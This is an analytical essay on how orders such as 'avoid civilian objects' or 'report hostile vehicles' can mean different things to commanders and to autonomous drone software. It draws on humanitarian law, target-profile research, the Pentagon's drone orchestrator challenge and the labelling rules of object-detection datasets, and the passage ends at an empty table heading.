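# When commanders and autonomous systems use the same word for different things: category mismatch in military tasking

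## What it means for a commander and a machine to use one word differently

A commander who orders a unit to fire on hostile vehicles, search buildings or keep away from civilian objects relies on the people in the unit to know which things each category covers. An autonomous system, such as a drone that carries out a task without a person steering it, lacks this knowledge. Its software has to tie each category to something it can compute with, such as a class of object that a camera can detect or a set of features on a stored map. Category mismatch is a difference between what a commander means by a word and what the system applies it to, and it can arise even when no part of the machine is faulty.

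Suppose a commander orders a team of reconnaissance drones to report the vehicles in an area and to stay 200 metres from every civilian object. The area contains 200 objects that the commander would count as civilian after looking at each one. The software has no detector for civilian objects, so its designers linked the phrase to a map layer, a stored set of geographic features of one kind with its own definition and date. This layer shows protected sites, and it contains 170 of the 200 objects and nothing else. The drones keep their distance from those 170 but treat the other 30, which might include an inhabited farmhouse and a village pump, as open ground.

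A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.126 square kilometres. If the 30 objects were points, far from one another and from any listed site, the drones would be free to enter about 3.8 square kilometres that the commander meant to close. Some of the 30 may get protection by luck, since a drone that stays 200 metres from a listed school also stays at least 150 metres from an unlisted farmhouse 50 metres down the road.

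### Where the 30 objects went

The phrase "civilian object" in the order is a command category, which is a word or phrase in an order, rule or law that sorts things for action and has the meaning the commander gives it. The order and the software certainly share only the label, meaning the bare words. A category's extension is all the actual things it applies to. In this area, the extension of "civilian object" has 200 members for the commander and 170 for the software.

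An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person or system can use to describe the world. A world model is everything an autonomous system represents about its surroundings: detected objects, map data, and the properties and relations it can store. The ontology limits what the world model can contain. If a surveyor forgot a clinic and the ontology already has a kind for clinics, somebody can quickly add the missing entry. But if the ontology has no property for whether people live in a building, the system can't record that a farmhouse is inhabited, even after more flights over it.

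Household robots run into the same problem. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, use the example of the request "bring me some milk". A person checks the refrigerator, and if there is none nearby, looks for a kitchen. A robot can do this only if somebody has encoded how milk, refrigerators and kitchens relate. They also observe that people convey goals to an autonomous system twice, first when engineers design it and again when a user operates it. In the drone example, the problem arose during design, when somebody chose protected sites as a stand-in for civilian objects, possibly years before the commander gave the order. One question Leahy and Siu leave open is how a robot could learn that its representation of a task is insufficient.

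Better sensors would not bring back the 30 objects. A drone with perfect cameras could trace the farmhouse's outline to the centimetre and correctly label it "building", which is a perception class (one of the labels that sensor software can assign to what it detects). But the software does not link "building" to "civilian object", because the rule about keeping 200 metres away uses only the map layer. The farmhouse would still have no circle around it, even though the system was working as designed.

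A recognition error occurs when a system misapplies its own class, for example by missing a truck that its class "truck" covers. More training data or a sharper camera may well fix that. One can tell the two problems apart by asking whether the mistake would persist if every component performed to specification, as a category mismatch would.

### Two sets under one label

Let H be the set of things the commander means by a label, and M the set of things to which the machine applies it. Things in both sets cause no problem. A mismatch occurs when the machine leaves out something the commander means, which is in H but not M, or includes something the commander does not mean, which is in M but not H. In the example, 170 things are in both sets, 30 are only in H, and none are only in M.

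Two standard measures describe the fit. Precision is the share of M that belongs to H, and recall is the share of H that M contains:

precision = |H ∩ M| / |M| = 170/170 = 100%

recall = |H ∩ M| / |H| = 170/200 = 85%

This case is treacherous because the layer's precision is perfect. An officer who picks sites from the layer and checks whether each is civilian will find that every one is. Only someone who starts with the objects in H on the ground and looks for each one in the layer will find the omissions. In the field nobody has a complete list of H, so nobody can calculate the recall without an independent survey. It is known to be 85% here only because the example stipulates that figure.

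How much harm each error does depends on how the order uses the category. "Civilian object" is used to hold the drones back, so they may wrongly approach something that is in H but not M. They would needlessly avoid something in M but not H, and perhaps miss the vehicles parked there. When the category is used to select targets, the more dangerous error is the opposite one. An enemy vehicle in H but not M escapes, while the weapon may strike something in M but not H that nobody meant it to strike. A single accuracy figure for the word is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless the order is also considered.

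Engineers generally calculate a detector's precision and recall by comparing its output with annotators' labels on test images. This measures recognition error but not any gap between the annotators' category and the commander's. Suppose the area holds 60 vehicles in the commander's sense. The perception class "vehicle" covers 50 of them, since it leaves out motorcycles, and the software finds 45 of the 50. The detector's recall is 45/50, or 90%, against its own class, but 45/60, or 75%, against the order. Even a detector that found all 50 would reach only 83% against the order.

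### Target profiles

Writers on autonomous weapons independently reached almost the same picture. In August 2019, the British non-profit Article 36, which promotes public scrutiny of weapons, published a discussion paper by Richard Moyes on target profiles. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data and other conditions that a weapon system treats as representing a target. Moyes separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery shell is in the first group because a person decides that the target is at a certain place, and the shell needs no model of the target. Landmines and homing missiles are in the second group. The commander does not know exactly where or when they will strike, because that depends on when sensor data match the profile.

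The paper draws the relation between intention and machine as two overlapping circles, one for intended targets (H) and one for things that match the profile (M). The simplest case is an anti-personnel mine whose profile is any weight above 10 kilograms. Its designers intend it for people, and in use for enemy combatants, but its pressure plate lets them describe a combatant only by weight, so other people, animals and vehicles also match. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile because fewer things press that hard. At the other extreme, a system that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships might match very little else. Moyes writes that the profile "is always only an approximation of intent", and expects the difference to cause more unintended results as a system meets more, and more varied, objects.

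His second example is closer to modern drones. A commander who wants to attack enemy armoured vehicles uses a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines, in an area where civilian vehicles are also present. The civilian vehicles are in M but not in H. Moyes notes that if the weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around. If the only vehicles in the area are ten armoured ones, precision is 100%. If there are also thirty civilian cars with warm engines, the same weapon's precision drops to 25%. Precision and recall therefore describe a profile in a particular place, and a figure measured on a desert range does not carry over to a town.

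The paper also objects to testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling a commander that it targets only armoured vehicles. In the set model, every such trial uses an object from H, so the trials can reveal missed targets but never unwanted matches.

*Target profiles and labels*, a later podcast episode by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), describes two layers of translation. First, designers turn a human concept into a pattern of data. Later, in use, the system compares data from the world with that pattern. Category mismatch enters at the first step and recognition error at the second. Minor gives missile defence systems as an example of a mismatch with grave results, because they have fired on civilian aircraft that also fell within the profile.

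The reconnaissance drones carry no weapons, so strictly speaking they have no target profile. The category that causes trouble for them marks things to avoid. Moyes considers the suggestion that weapons might also model things to spare, and the overlap of the two circles matters just as much in that case. He was arguing for regulation, including a ban on systems that target people, but the diagram is useful whether or not one accepts the rules he bases on it.

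### Kinds of mismatch

H and M can come apart for several reasons, and the reason largely decides what would help.

| Kind of mismatch | What the commander means | What the system applies |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted boundary | Vehicles, motorcycles included | A class "vehicle" that begins at cars |
| Different granularity | Each of six buildings in a hospital compound | One point at the compound's gate |
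| Missing property | Houses with people in them | All houses, since it cannot store occupancy |
| Stale date | Schools in use today | Schools in use when surveyors compiled the layer |
| Purpose against appearance | A shed that holds the village's grain | Sheds of a certain shape and size |

A shifted boundary is the most obvious of these differences, and engineers can often correct it once somebody notices. Differences of granularity are easier to overlook because both sides agree that the hospital is there. But if the system measures 200 metres from the gate, and the furthest ward is 150 metres behind it, a drone approaching from the back can come within 50 metres of the ward and still satisfy the rule.

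If the system has no information about whether houses are inhabited, it can treat them all as inhabited, which puts empty houses in M but not H, or treat none as inhabited, which puts inhabited houses in H but not M. Adjusting a threshold can't fix this. Outdated information can produce both errors at once. For example, if a school closes and another opens across the road, the system may still count the old school and miss the new one.

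The hardest case is probably a category that people define by purpose and software detects by appearance. A grain store and an ammunition store can have the same walls and roof, and one can become the other overnight, so even a perfect photograph would not be enough to tell them apart. "Civilian object" is such a category, since the law of armed conflict defines it as anything that is not a military objective, and an object's use can make it a military objective.

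More than one kind of mismatch can occur at once. If villagers turned a barn into a clinic last month, the layer is out of date, and camera images won't reveal the error because the building still looks like a barn.

### Vague and ambiguous orders

This mismatch is different from unclear language, so commanders may not be able to fix it just by speaking more exactly. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an instruction to a robot can be unclear. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague, because "thoroughly" has no definite boundary. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if there are several apples. An order to fetch a toy car from under the table leaves the robot uncertain if it cannot see whether the car is there.

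Category mismatch can occur without any of these. The commander in the example could classify all 200 objects without hesitation, and the layer is a list with definite members. Both categories are sharp, and each side has complete information about how it uses its own, but the two categories still differ.

This is arguably still ambiguity, since Sun and colleagues define an ambiguous expression as one that maps to two or more distinct interpretations, and "civilian object" has two here. The practical difference is that the robot facing several apples has all the candidates in view and can ask which one the user wants. In a category mismatch, the commander has one interpretation and the system has another, so neither has a reason to ask. KnowNo, a planning framework that Sun and colleagues discuss, generates several candidate actions and lets a robot ask for help when it cannot settle on one.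 If designers have tied a phrase to a single map layer, there is only one candidate, so the system does not ask.

Whether a machine can ask for clarification also depends on its ontology. Sun and colleagues describe another planner, OSSA, that is told to clear a table. It stores a whole apple in the cabinet but requests more information about a cut one. OSSA can ask because it represents whether an apple is whole or cut. A planner without that property would put both apples away without asking.

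The commander's word can also be vague. If the order were to avoid "populated areas", the commander's category would have no sharp boundary, but the software would still need a threshold number of inhabitants. Any threshold its designers chose would conflict with some reasonable readings of the order.

### Plain-language orders for drone fleets

The commander in the example talks to the drones roughly as one would talk to a platoon. Earlier experiments with groups of military robots mostly did not require this. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), the US Navy's SWARM event put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST event used choreographed manoeuvres. Choreography needs few shared categories because the designers decide beforehand what each vehicle does.

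The Pentagon wants to give orders to drone fleets in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine execution across a mixed fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then directed the Warfare Group, wanted people to be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. Keeping 200 metres from every civilian object is one such constraint.

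Some of the sample orders leave more room for mismatch than others. DIU's guidance to companies, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), includes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which leaves almost none because it identifies the vehicles by number. Another sample tells the fleet to wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which depends on what counts as a "threat". An unarmed scout drone may or may not count, and the software will classify it one way or the other even if the commander would disagree. A further DIU example, in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, resembles the order to the reconnaissance team: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". The fleet can avoid only the radars that its world model contains or its sensors can detect.

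An operator who points out a specific target avoids the difficulty, at least for that target. In Swarm Forge, a military experiment on 8 January 2026, a lead drone and three followers struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what needed to be hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. The machine needed a category "enemy tank" that matched the operator's if the narrator's account is right, but not if Auterion's is.

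Some of the people close to the challenge want to confine generative AI to translation. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* reports that two of the selected entries include an open-source OpenAI model. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the paper that the model would only convert spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or take part in targeting. This limit may be a sensible guard against a chatbot steering drones, but it does little about category mismatch, because translation is one of the steps at which "civilian object" can turn into "protected-sites layer". The stakes rise in the later stages of the challenge, which extend to "target-related awareness and sharing", where a thing in M but not in H could become a target.

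The parties also cannot count on clarifying a word's meaning during a mission. The guidance requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent communications, and calls for realistic displays of connectivity and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". The commander's best chance to discover a mismatch is therefore before launch. Human subordinates can give a backbrief then, telling the commander how they intend to carry out the mission so that the commander can correct a misunderstanding before they act. The machine's nearest equivalent is a plan preview, a display or text that shows the system's planned actions before a person approves them. Donovan said that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A preview that draws its circles from the protected-sites layer would show the commander 170 correct circles.

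On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced progress on the program. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation concentrated on software that can scale up, works with any make of vehicle and lets operators task, manage and understand the fleet. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. An entry could do well on workload and on the variety of vehicles it handles even with 30 objects missing from its map, because neither measure compares what the operator meant with what the fleet applied. The department has promised to publish the results once the challenge is complete, and they may show whether the evaluators also made that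 comparison.

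## What commanders mean by hostile, civilian object, vehicle and building

To compare what an operator meant with what a fleet applied, someone must first establish what the operator meant, which takes more knowledge than the words suggest. A treaty defines "civilian object", and the armed forces write their own rules for "hostile". For "vehicle" and "building", a commander mostly relies on ordinary English and on the listener understanding the order's purpose.

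### Civilian object

The definition of a civilian object comes from a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, which lawyers call Additional Protocol I. Article 52(1) defines civilian objects by exclusion, as all objects that are not military objectives. Article 50(1) similarly defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups.

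A person therefore has to know what a military objective is. Article 52(2) sets two conditions, and an object that fails either one is civilian. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Tanks and warships contribute to military action by their nature. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives examples of objects that contribute in other ways: a hill through its location, a hotel through its present use by troops staying there temporarily, and a bridge through the enemy's intention to cross it soon. The ICRC points out that the signs of such an intention are subtle and depend on context.

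Objects can also move in and out of the category quickly. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle can be a military objective only while that use lasts. Its shape and colour are the same before, during and after the trip. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to strike utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers could easily react to similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

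The treaty's negative definition also covers things nobody has thought about. Someone applying it treats a pump or a haystack as civilian unless there is a reason not to. A map layer of protected sites reverses this default, because an object counts as civilian only if somebody has added it to the layer. The reconnaissance drones that flew past an inhabited farmhouse had such a layer. More diligent surveyors would have omitted fewer objects, but no survey can list everything that is not a military objective.

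The commander in that example did not mean exactly the treaty's category, either. Fence posts and parked cars are civilian objects under Article 52(1), and drones that stayed 200 metres from all of them would have almost nowhere to fly. The treaty does not require an unarmed drone to keep that distance from a farmhouse. The commander used a legal term but narrowed its meaning to fit the purpose of the order, without saying so. People do this all the time, and a human subordinate would probably understand.

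Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is unclear whether such an object is helping military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 50(1) contains a similar presumption for people.

States disagree about how much doubt should prevent an attack. Sari (2026) collects their positions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under the British manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Under an ICRC commentary, attackers should look for more information even when the doubt is slight, but many lawyers reject this as unrealistic.

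Suppose analysts think there is a 60% chance that the enemy is running a command post in a house. That would meet Norway's test but probably not France's, so two allied officers watching the same video could classify the house differently. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs varies with the military advantage at stake and the risk from misidentifying the target. If that is right, no single confidence setting in software could reproduce the category.

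### Verifying a particular object

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must also take every feasible step to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object, not to its class. Even if mobile rocket launchers as a class are military objectives by nature, that does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

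The treaty's wording supports this reading, since it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and drafts going back to 1958 used similar language. Court rulings support it too. Dragomir Milošević, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, defended attacks by pointing to the character of the zones where they took place. The Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected this argument and held that civilian objects must be distinguished from military objectives case by case. A system that marks part of a map as military and treats everything inside it alike would make the same mistake.

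Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the object in law, and individuation. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the earlier work was about.

A long truck under netting in a farmyard might be an enemy launcher. Analysts collect drone video and intercepted radio traffic, and check how old the video is and whether the truck might be a decoy. Someone then decides that an enemy launcher in that position is a military objective and that no other rule forbids attacking it. Just before the strike, someone confirms that the truck in the sights is the one in the video, not another that has since parked there.

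Dividing the duty this way helps to locate errors. Software that mistakes the lorry for a launcher has made a recognition error. A category mismatch is more likely to arise in the legal characterisation. For example, software might correctly recognise a launcher in a museum yard but class it as a military objective because its designers put every launcher in that category. Destroying a museum piece would offer no military advantage, so the launcher would be a civilian object under the treaty.

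The duty also continues after somebody approves the target. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Target lists can therefore go out of date, as can no-strike lists, which name things that forces should not attack.

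The duty to verify requires a commander to do everything feasible, but a commander who does so can still be wrong about the house. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the risk to one's own troops and the demand for scarce reconnaissance aircraft.

Sari applies the analysis to two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The first is based on the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. Sari considers this match fairly direct, because the emission the system detects is the feature that defines the category. The second is based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition that compares camera images with features it has learned for each type of target. Those features are proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the result depends on how well they correspond to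 the legal category.

Even the Harpy's match may be looser than this suggests, because a signature presumably identifies a type of radar and not its owner, and a neutral country could operate the same type nearby. Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether a machine may lawfully make any of these legal judgements, but both hold that what matters is the status of the thing actually struck, at the time of the strike.

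### Hostile

Soldiers take the meaning of "hostile" from their rules of engagement, which the US handbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020) calls "the commanders' tools for regulating the use of force". Under the US standing rules, someone can be hostile by belonging to a declared hostile force, committing a hostile act or demonstrating hostile intent. These rules date from June 2005 and were still current when the handbook appeared. Troops usually get a much shorter version, often on a pocket-sized card.

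Once the appropriate US authority declares a force hostile, it is a "declared hostile force", and soldiers may engage its members without first seeing them do anything threatening, although Article 41 of Additional Protocol I still protects those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. To apply "hostile" in this sense, a soldier has to know which forces the authority has declared hostile, whether the declaration still stands, and whether a particular person or vehicle belongs to one of them. A camera can help only with the last of these, by showing uniforms or markings.

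Suppose a foreign brigade has 40 vehicles parked in a valley, none of them threatening anyone, and the authority declares the brigade hostile at noon. The number of vehicles in the valley that count as hostile goes from 0 to 40, even though video from 11:59 and 12:01 would look the same.

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the authorities have designated for protection. Force that directly hinders the mission of US forces also counts. The definition depends on conduct, and a camera can record some of it, such as a muzzle flash, but someone still has to work out what the shots were aimed at. Guests firing into the air at a wedding also produce muzzle flashes. A militia shooting at a rival militia commits a hostile act under these rules only if the victims are designated for protection or the shooting directly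 hinders the US mission.

Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which people have to infer. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) is a study of this concept. The standing rules allow soldiers at any level to judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. A pickup that speeds towards a checkpoint may be carrying a bomb or a woman in labour. The soldiers might consider whether the driver ignored a warning, what happened on that road yesterday and where the nearest hospital is, most of which an image of the pickup would not show.

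Hostile acts and hostile intent are tied to self-defence. In the released text of the rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that unit commanders always retain the right and obligation to defend their units against either. So hostility in these senses depends on who is under threat, and it can end within seconds. A gunman with no link to a declared hostile force who throws away the rifle and runs may no longer be hostile. A member of a declared hostile force who did the same would generally remain hostile until captured, wounded or clearly surrendering.

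Consider an order to report hostile vehicles. A human subordinate would know from the briefing whether the commander means the declared brigade, anyone who opens fire, or both. A designer might link "hostile" to a list of the brigade's vehicle types. This roughly captures declared hostility, though it would also include a tank that friendly forces had captured. But it would leave out an ordinary pickup with a machine gun in the back, even while the gun was firing at the unit. (Command systems use "hostile" as the name of a display symbol as well, which adds a further meaning.)

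An object can also be neither hostile nor civilian. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross may be a military objective rather than a civilian object, but nobody would call it hostile. A system with only these two labels would mislabel any such bridge.

### Vehicle

The best-known discussion of "vehicle" comes from legal philosophy. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this open texture. However carefully people draft a rule, cases will arise that they did not foresee, and somebody will have to decide whether the word covers them.

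Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied in 1958 with the case of citizens who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck seems to be in the core of "vehicle", yet it is doubtful whether a rule against vehicles was meant to keep out a monument. Fuller concluded that one cannot apply even an easy word without asking what the rule is for.

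Military orders raise the same problem. A burnt-out tank on a road does not count as a vehicle if the commander wants to know how many vehicles the enemy can move tonight, but it does if the commander wants to know what is blocking the road. A tank on a transporter might count as one vehicle or two. The commander probably has not thought about either case, so what "vehicle" includes here is undecided until someone asks.

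Experimental evidence suggests that giving a machine a written definition can make its category match the commander's less closely. The evidence comes from a debate about how American judges should find the ordinary meaning of a word. Many consult dictionaries, and some now search large collections of text, called corpora, to see how people commonly use the word. Lee and Mouritsen, in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), defend the use of corpora and use "vehicle" as a test case. They report on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that neither "airplane" nor "bicycle" is among the 50 words most closely associated with "vehicle". They found a few texts that call a bicycle a vehicle and none that call an airplane one.

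In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) checked whether these methods match what people think. For the first experiment, Tobia recruited 206 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly split them into three groups. Everyone judged, yes or no, whether each of ten things belonged to a category.

One group answered questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" A second group received a dictionary definition of "vehicle", which included "a means of carrying or transporting something", but Tobia told them it defined an invented word, "ailac". A third group also judged whether things were ailacs, using information from a corpus about the words that usually appear near "vehicle", such as "electric", "motor" and "armored". The invented word prevented the second and third groups from using what they already knew about vehicles.

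People given the dictionary definition sometimes applied "vehicle" very broadly, even to a pair of roller skates. People given the corpus data did better on typical examples such as cars than on less typical ones such as mopeds and airplanes. Tobia estimates that, across the experiments, the two methods diverged from ordinary judgement by 20–35% on average, and by 80–100% for the hardest examples. Later experiments tested words other than "vehicle" and included law students and US judges, whose judgements were very similar to those of ordinary people.

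Much like software, the people judging ailacs had a definition or a set of typical associations, but not the concept behind it. If a commander tried to be precise by giving a system the dictionary definition of "vehicle", it might report wheelbarrows. A list of typical examples might be too narrow and leave out motorcycles.

The experiments are limited evidence about orders because the participants were not soldiers, and Tobia asked the first group about the bare noun, without giving a purpose such as protecting a park or clearing a road. The agreement between judges and lay people suggests that a commander and a human subordinate will usually share the everyday concept without defining it. It does not show that they would agree about the burnt-out tank, where the answer depends on the purpose of the order.

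### Building

People call something a building because of its structure (walls and a roof fixed to the ground), its function (such as housing a family or treating the sick) or its occupancy (whether anyone is inside). An ordinary house with a family at home meets all three criteria, so nobody needs to say which one they are using. A tent hospital or a ruined barracks can meet one and fail another.

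A tent hospital fails the structural test, at least if a building has to be permanent. It passes the other tests because it does a hospital's work and is full of people. Its structure doesn't affect its legal protection as a medical unit, since Article 8(e) of Additional Protocol I says such units may be "fixed or mobile, permanent or temporary".

Armed guards at the entrance do not necessarily remove the protection either. Under Article 13, posting sentries does not count as an act harmful to the enemy, and neither does staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves or their patients. An observer who saw only tents and men with rifles could easily mistake the place for a military camp.

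The ruined barracks is nearly the opposite case. Enough of its walls may be standing for a camera system to classify it as a building, and the map may still show it as a barracks, but it no longer houses troops. If it contributes nothing to military action and destroying it would bring no advantage, it is a civilian object despite its label on the map. It could become a military objective again through use if enemy observers climbed what is left of the tower. The presumption in Article 52(3) would not help much in a doubtful case, because it covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and barracks do not.

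Suppose a village has 30 intact houses, 8 of them empty. It also has 4 hospital tents full of patients and one roofless barracks with a family sheltering in the cellar. By structure, there are 30 buildings. By function, there are 34 if we count the houses and tents but not the barracks. By occupancy, there are 27, counting the 22 inhabited houses, the 4 tents and the barracks.

The structural and occupancy tests disagree about 13 things. Eight houses pass only the structural test, while the tents and the barracks pass only the occupancy test. The two counts still differ by only 3, so an officer who checked that a system had found about the right number of buildings would miss the disagreement.

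The test a commander means depends on the task. Someone who orders a search for survivors wants the tents and the cellar included. Someone who wants a drone to land on a flat roof needs structure, and the barracks is no use. Someone estimating how many families a relief convoy must supply would start with occupancy, then leave out the hospital. People switch between these senses without noticing because the task makes the right one obvious.

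### What a camera could observe

The table below lists what a person must know to apply each word. "Use" includes conduct, "time" means whether a fact holds at the moment of action, and "intention" means the intention of the enemy or of the person under observation. The table omits the commander's own reason for giving the order, which matters in every row but can't be detected by a sensor pointed at the ground.

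| Word | Appearance | Use | Time | Authority | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian object | Helps | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed if the enemy may plan to use the object |
| Hostile: declared force | Helps to show membership | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Hostile: hostile act | Helps | Needed | Needed | Needed to know whom the rules protect | Sometimes, to rule out an accident |
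| Hostile: hostile intent | Helps | Needed | Needed | Needed to know whom the rules protect | Needed |
| Vehicle | Needed | Sometimes | Sometimes, as with wrecks | Not needed | Not needed |
| Building | Needed | Needed for function or occupancy | Needed for function or occupancy | Not needed | Not needed |
| **Could a camera observe it?** | **Yes** | **Partly, if visible from outside** | **Partly, while it is watching** | **No** | **No, only conduct that hints at it** |

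## How sensor software forms its classes

Software has no category until people build one, even where a camera can observe the property that matters. They choose a list of labels, write rules for applying them, and pay annotators to draw boxes around examples in thousands of images. A neural network then learns to draw similar boxes on new images. Each step affects which objects end up in a perception class such as "vehicle", and the people making these decisions rarely have a commander's order in mind.

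### From a list of labels to a tracked object

The software can only name an object using a label from its list. In *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017), experts in interpreting aerial images chose 15 categories for 2,806 such images, based on how common each kind of object was and how valuable it would be in real applications. They split vehicles into "small" and "large" because the two look obviously different from the air.

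Developers tend to drop classes for rare objects. Annotators sorted the objects in nuScenes, a set of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, into 23 classes. For the public detection challenge, the organisers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten (*nuScenes*, 2020). Ambulances were the rarest class, so they were marked "void", as were police vehicles. A network trained only for that challenge has no class for ambulances, even though the law of armed conflict gives medical vehicles special protection.

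Written rules then set the limits of each label. VisDrone is a set of images and video that drones took over 14 Chinese cities. Its rules, given in *Vision Meets Drones* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2018), class someone standing or walking as a "pedestrian" and anyone else as a "person", so a pedestrian who sits down becomes a "person". EAGLE, a set of photographs from German research flights, has separate classes for small and large vehicles. In borderline cases, *EAGLE* (Azimi, Bahmanyar and colleagues, 2020) counts a vehicle with one cabin as small if its width or height is below a threshold that an expert picked.

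These rules can be inconsistent. *Mixed Signals* (2025) includes the full instructions for annotating laser scans of traffic. Its published definitions group mopeds with motorcycles, but the annotators' instructions list them with Segways. Annotators are told in one line not to label unclear objects and in another to use an "unsure" category. The class "electric vehicle" means the small golf-cart-like vehicles that the researchers used to collect data, so a battery-powered family car is labeled "car". In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), practitioners complained of ambiguous instructions and of datasets with no record of how they were annotated. One said of clients' guidelines that "we frequently revise them to improve efficiency".

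Human labelling adds its own conventions. xView is a set of satellite images with 60 classes, and some of its creators worked at the unit that later became DIU, which launched the drone-fleet challenge. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) arranges many of the classes in a hierarchy, with "pickup truck" and "cargo truck" under "truck". Annotators used the parent label when they could not tell what kind of truck they were looking at, so "truck" in the finished data mostly marks trucks that nobody could identify more closely. Software that searches only for that label will skip every pickup that an annotator recognised.

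Annotators also left out objects that were less than about 20% visible. Experts labelled a sample from each batch, and the batch passed if its precision was at least 75% and its recall at least 95% against their labels. A batch could thus pass with a quarter of its boxes matching nothing the experts had marked. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Scale AI labelled nuScenes and did not document its quality checks. The nuScenes team also discarded every box that contained no laser or radar points, since the object was probably hidden or far away.

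*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) defines a classification error in such labels as two boxes that overlap by more than 70% of their combined area but have different labels. This rule will catch real mistakes, but it would also flag cases where two people draw the line between cars and vans differently and neither is wrong.

Training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble the annotators'. The network learns whatever visual patterns predict the label, and it learns rare classes badly. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) counts 316,138 buildings in xView but only 55 helicopters. xView's hierarchy puts "hut/tent" under "building", so by rule a hospital tent belongs to the building class. Yet the first detectors that Lam and colleagues trained in 2018 scored below 0.1% on huts and tents in average precision, a measure that combines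 precision and recall. These detectors are old, but they illustrate how software can fail to recognize an object that belongs to a class by rule, which is a recognition error by the definitions used here.

The trained network gives each box a score, and someone has to choose a threshold below which the software ignores the box. Suppose a parked trailer scores 0.4 as a "vehicle". The software will report it as a vehicle if the threshold is 0.3 but ignore it if the threshold is 0.5. An engineer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore also shrinks the class, usually excluding its odd-looking members first.

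Finally, tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object. The nuScenes annotators gave each object a single class for the whole scene, so a van that unfolded into a market stall would still be labelled a van. The organisers of the tracking challenge dropped three classes of mostly stationary objects, including construction vehicles, so nuScenes tests whether software can detect a bulldozer but not whether it can track one.

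### What "vehicle" covers in different datasets

The table shows how six datasets treat three things that a commander might or might not count as vehicles. Five of the datasets appear above. The sixth, from *FAIR1M* (2021), is a set of high-resolution overhead images with nine specific vehicle classes and an extra class called "other-vehicle".

| Dataset | Trailer | Ambulance | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
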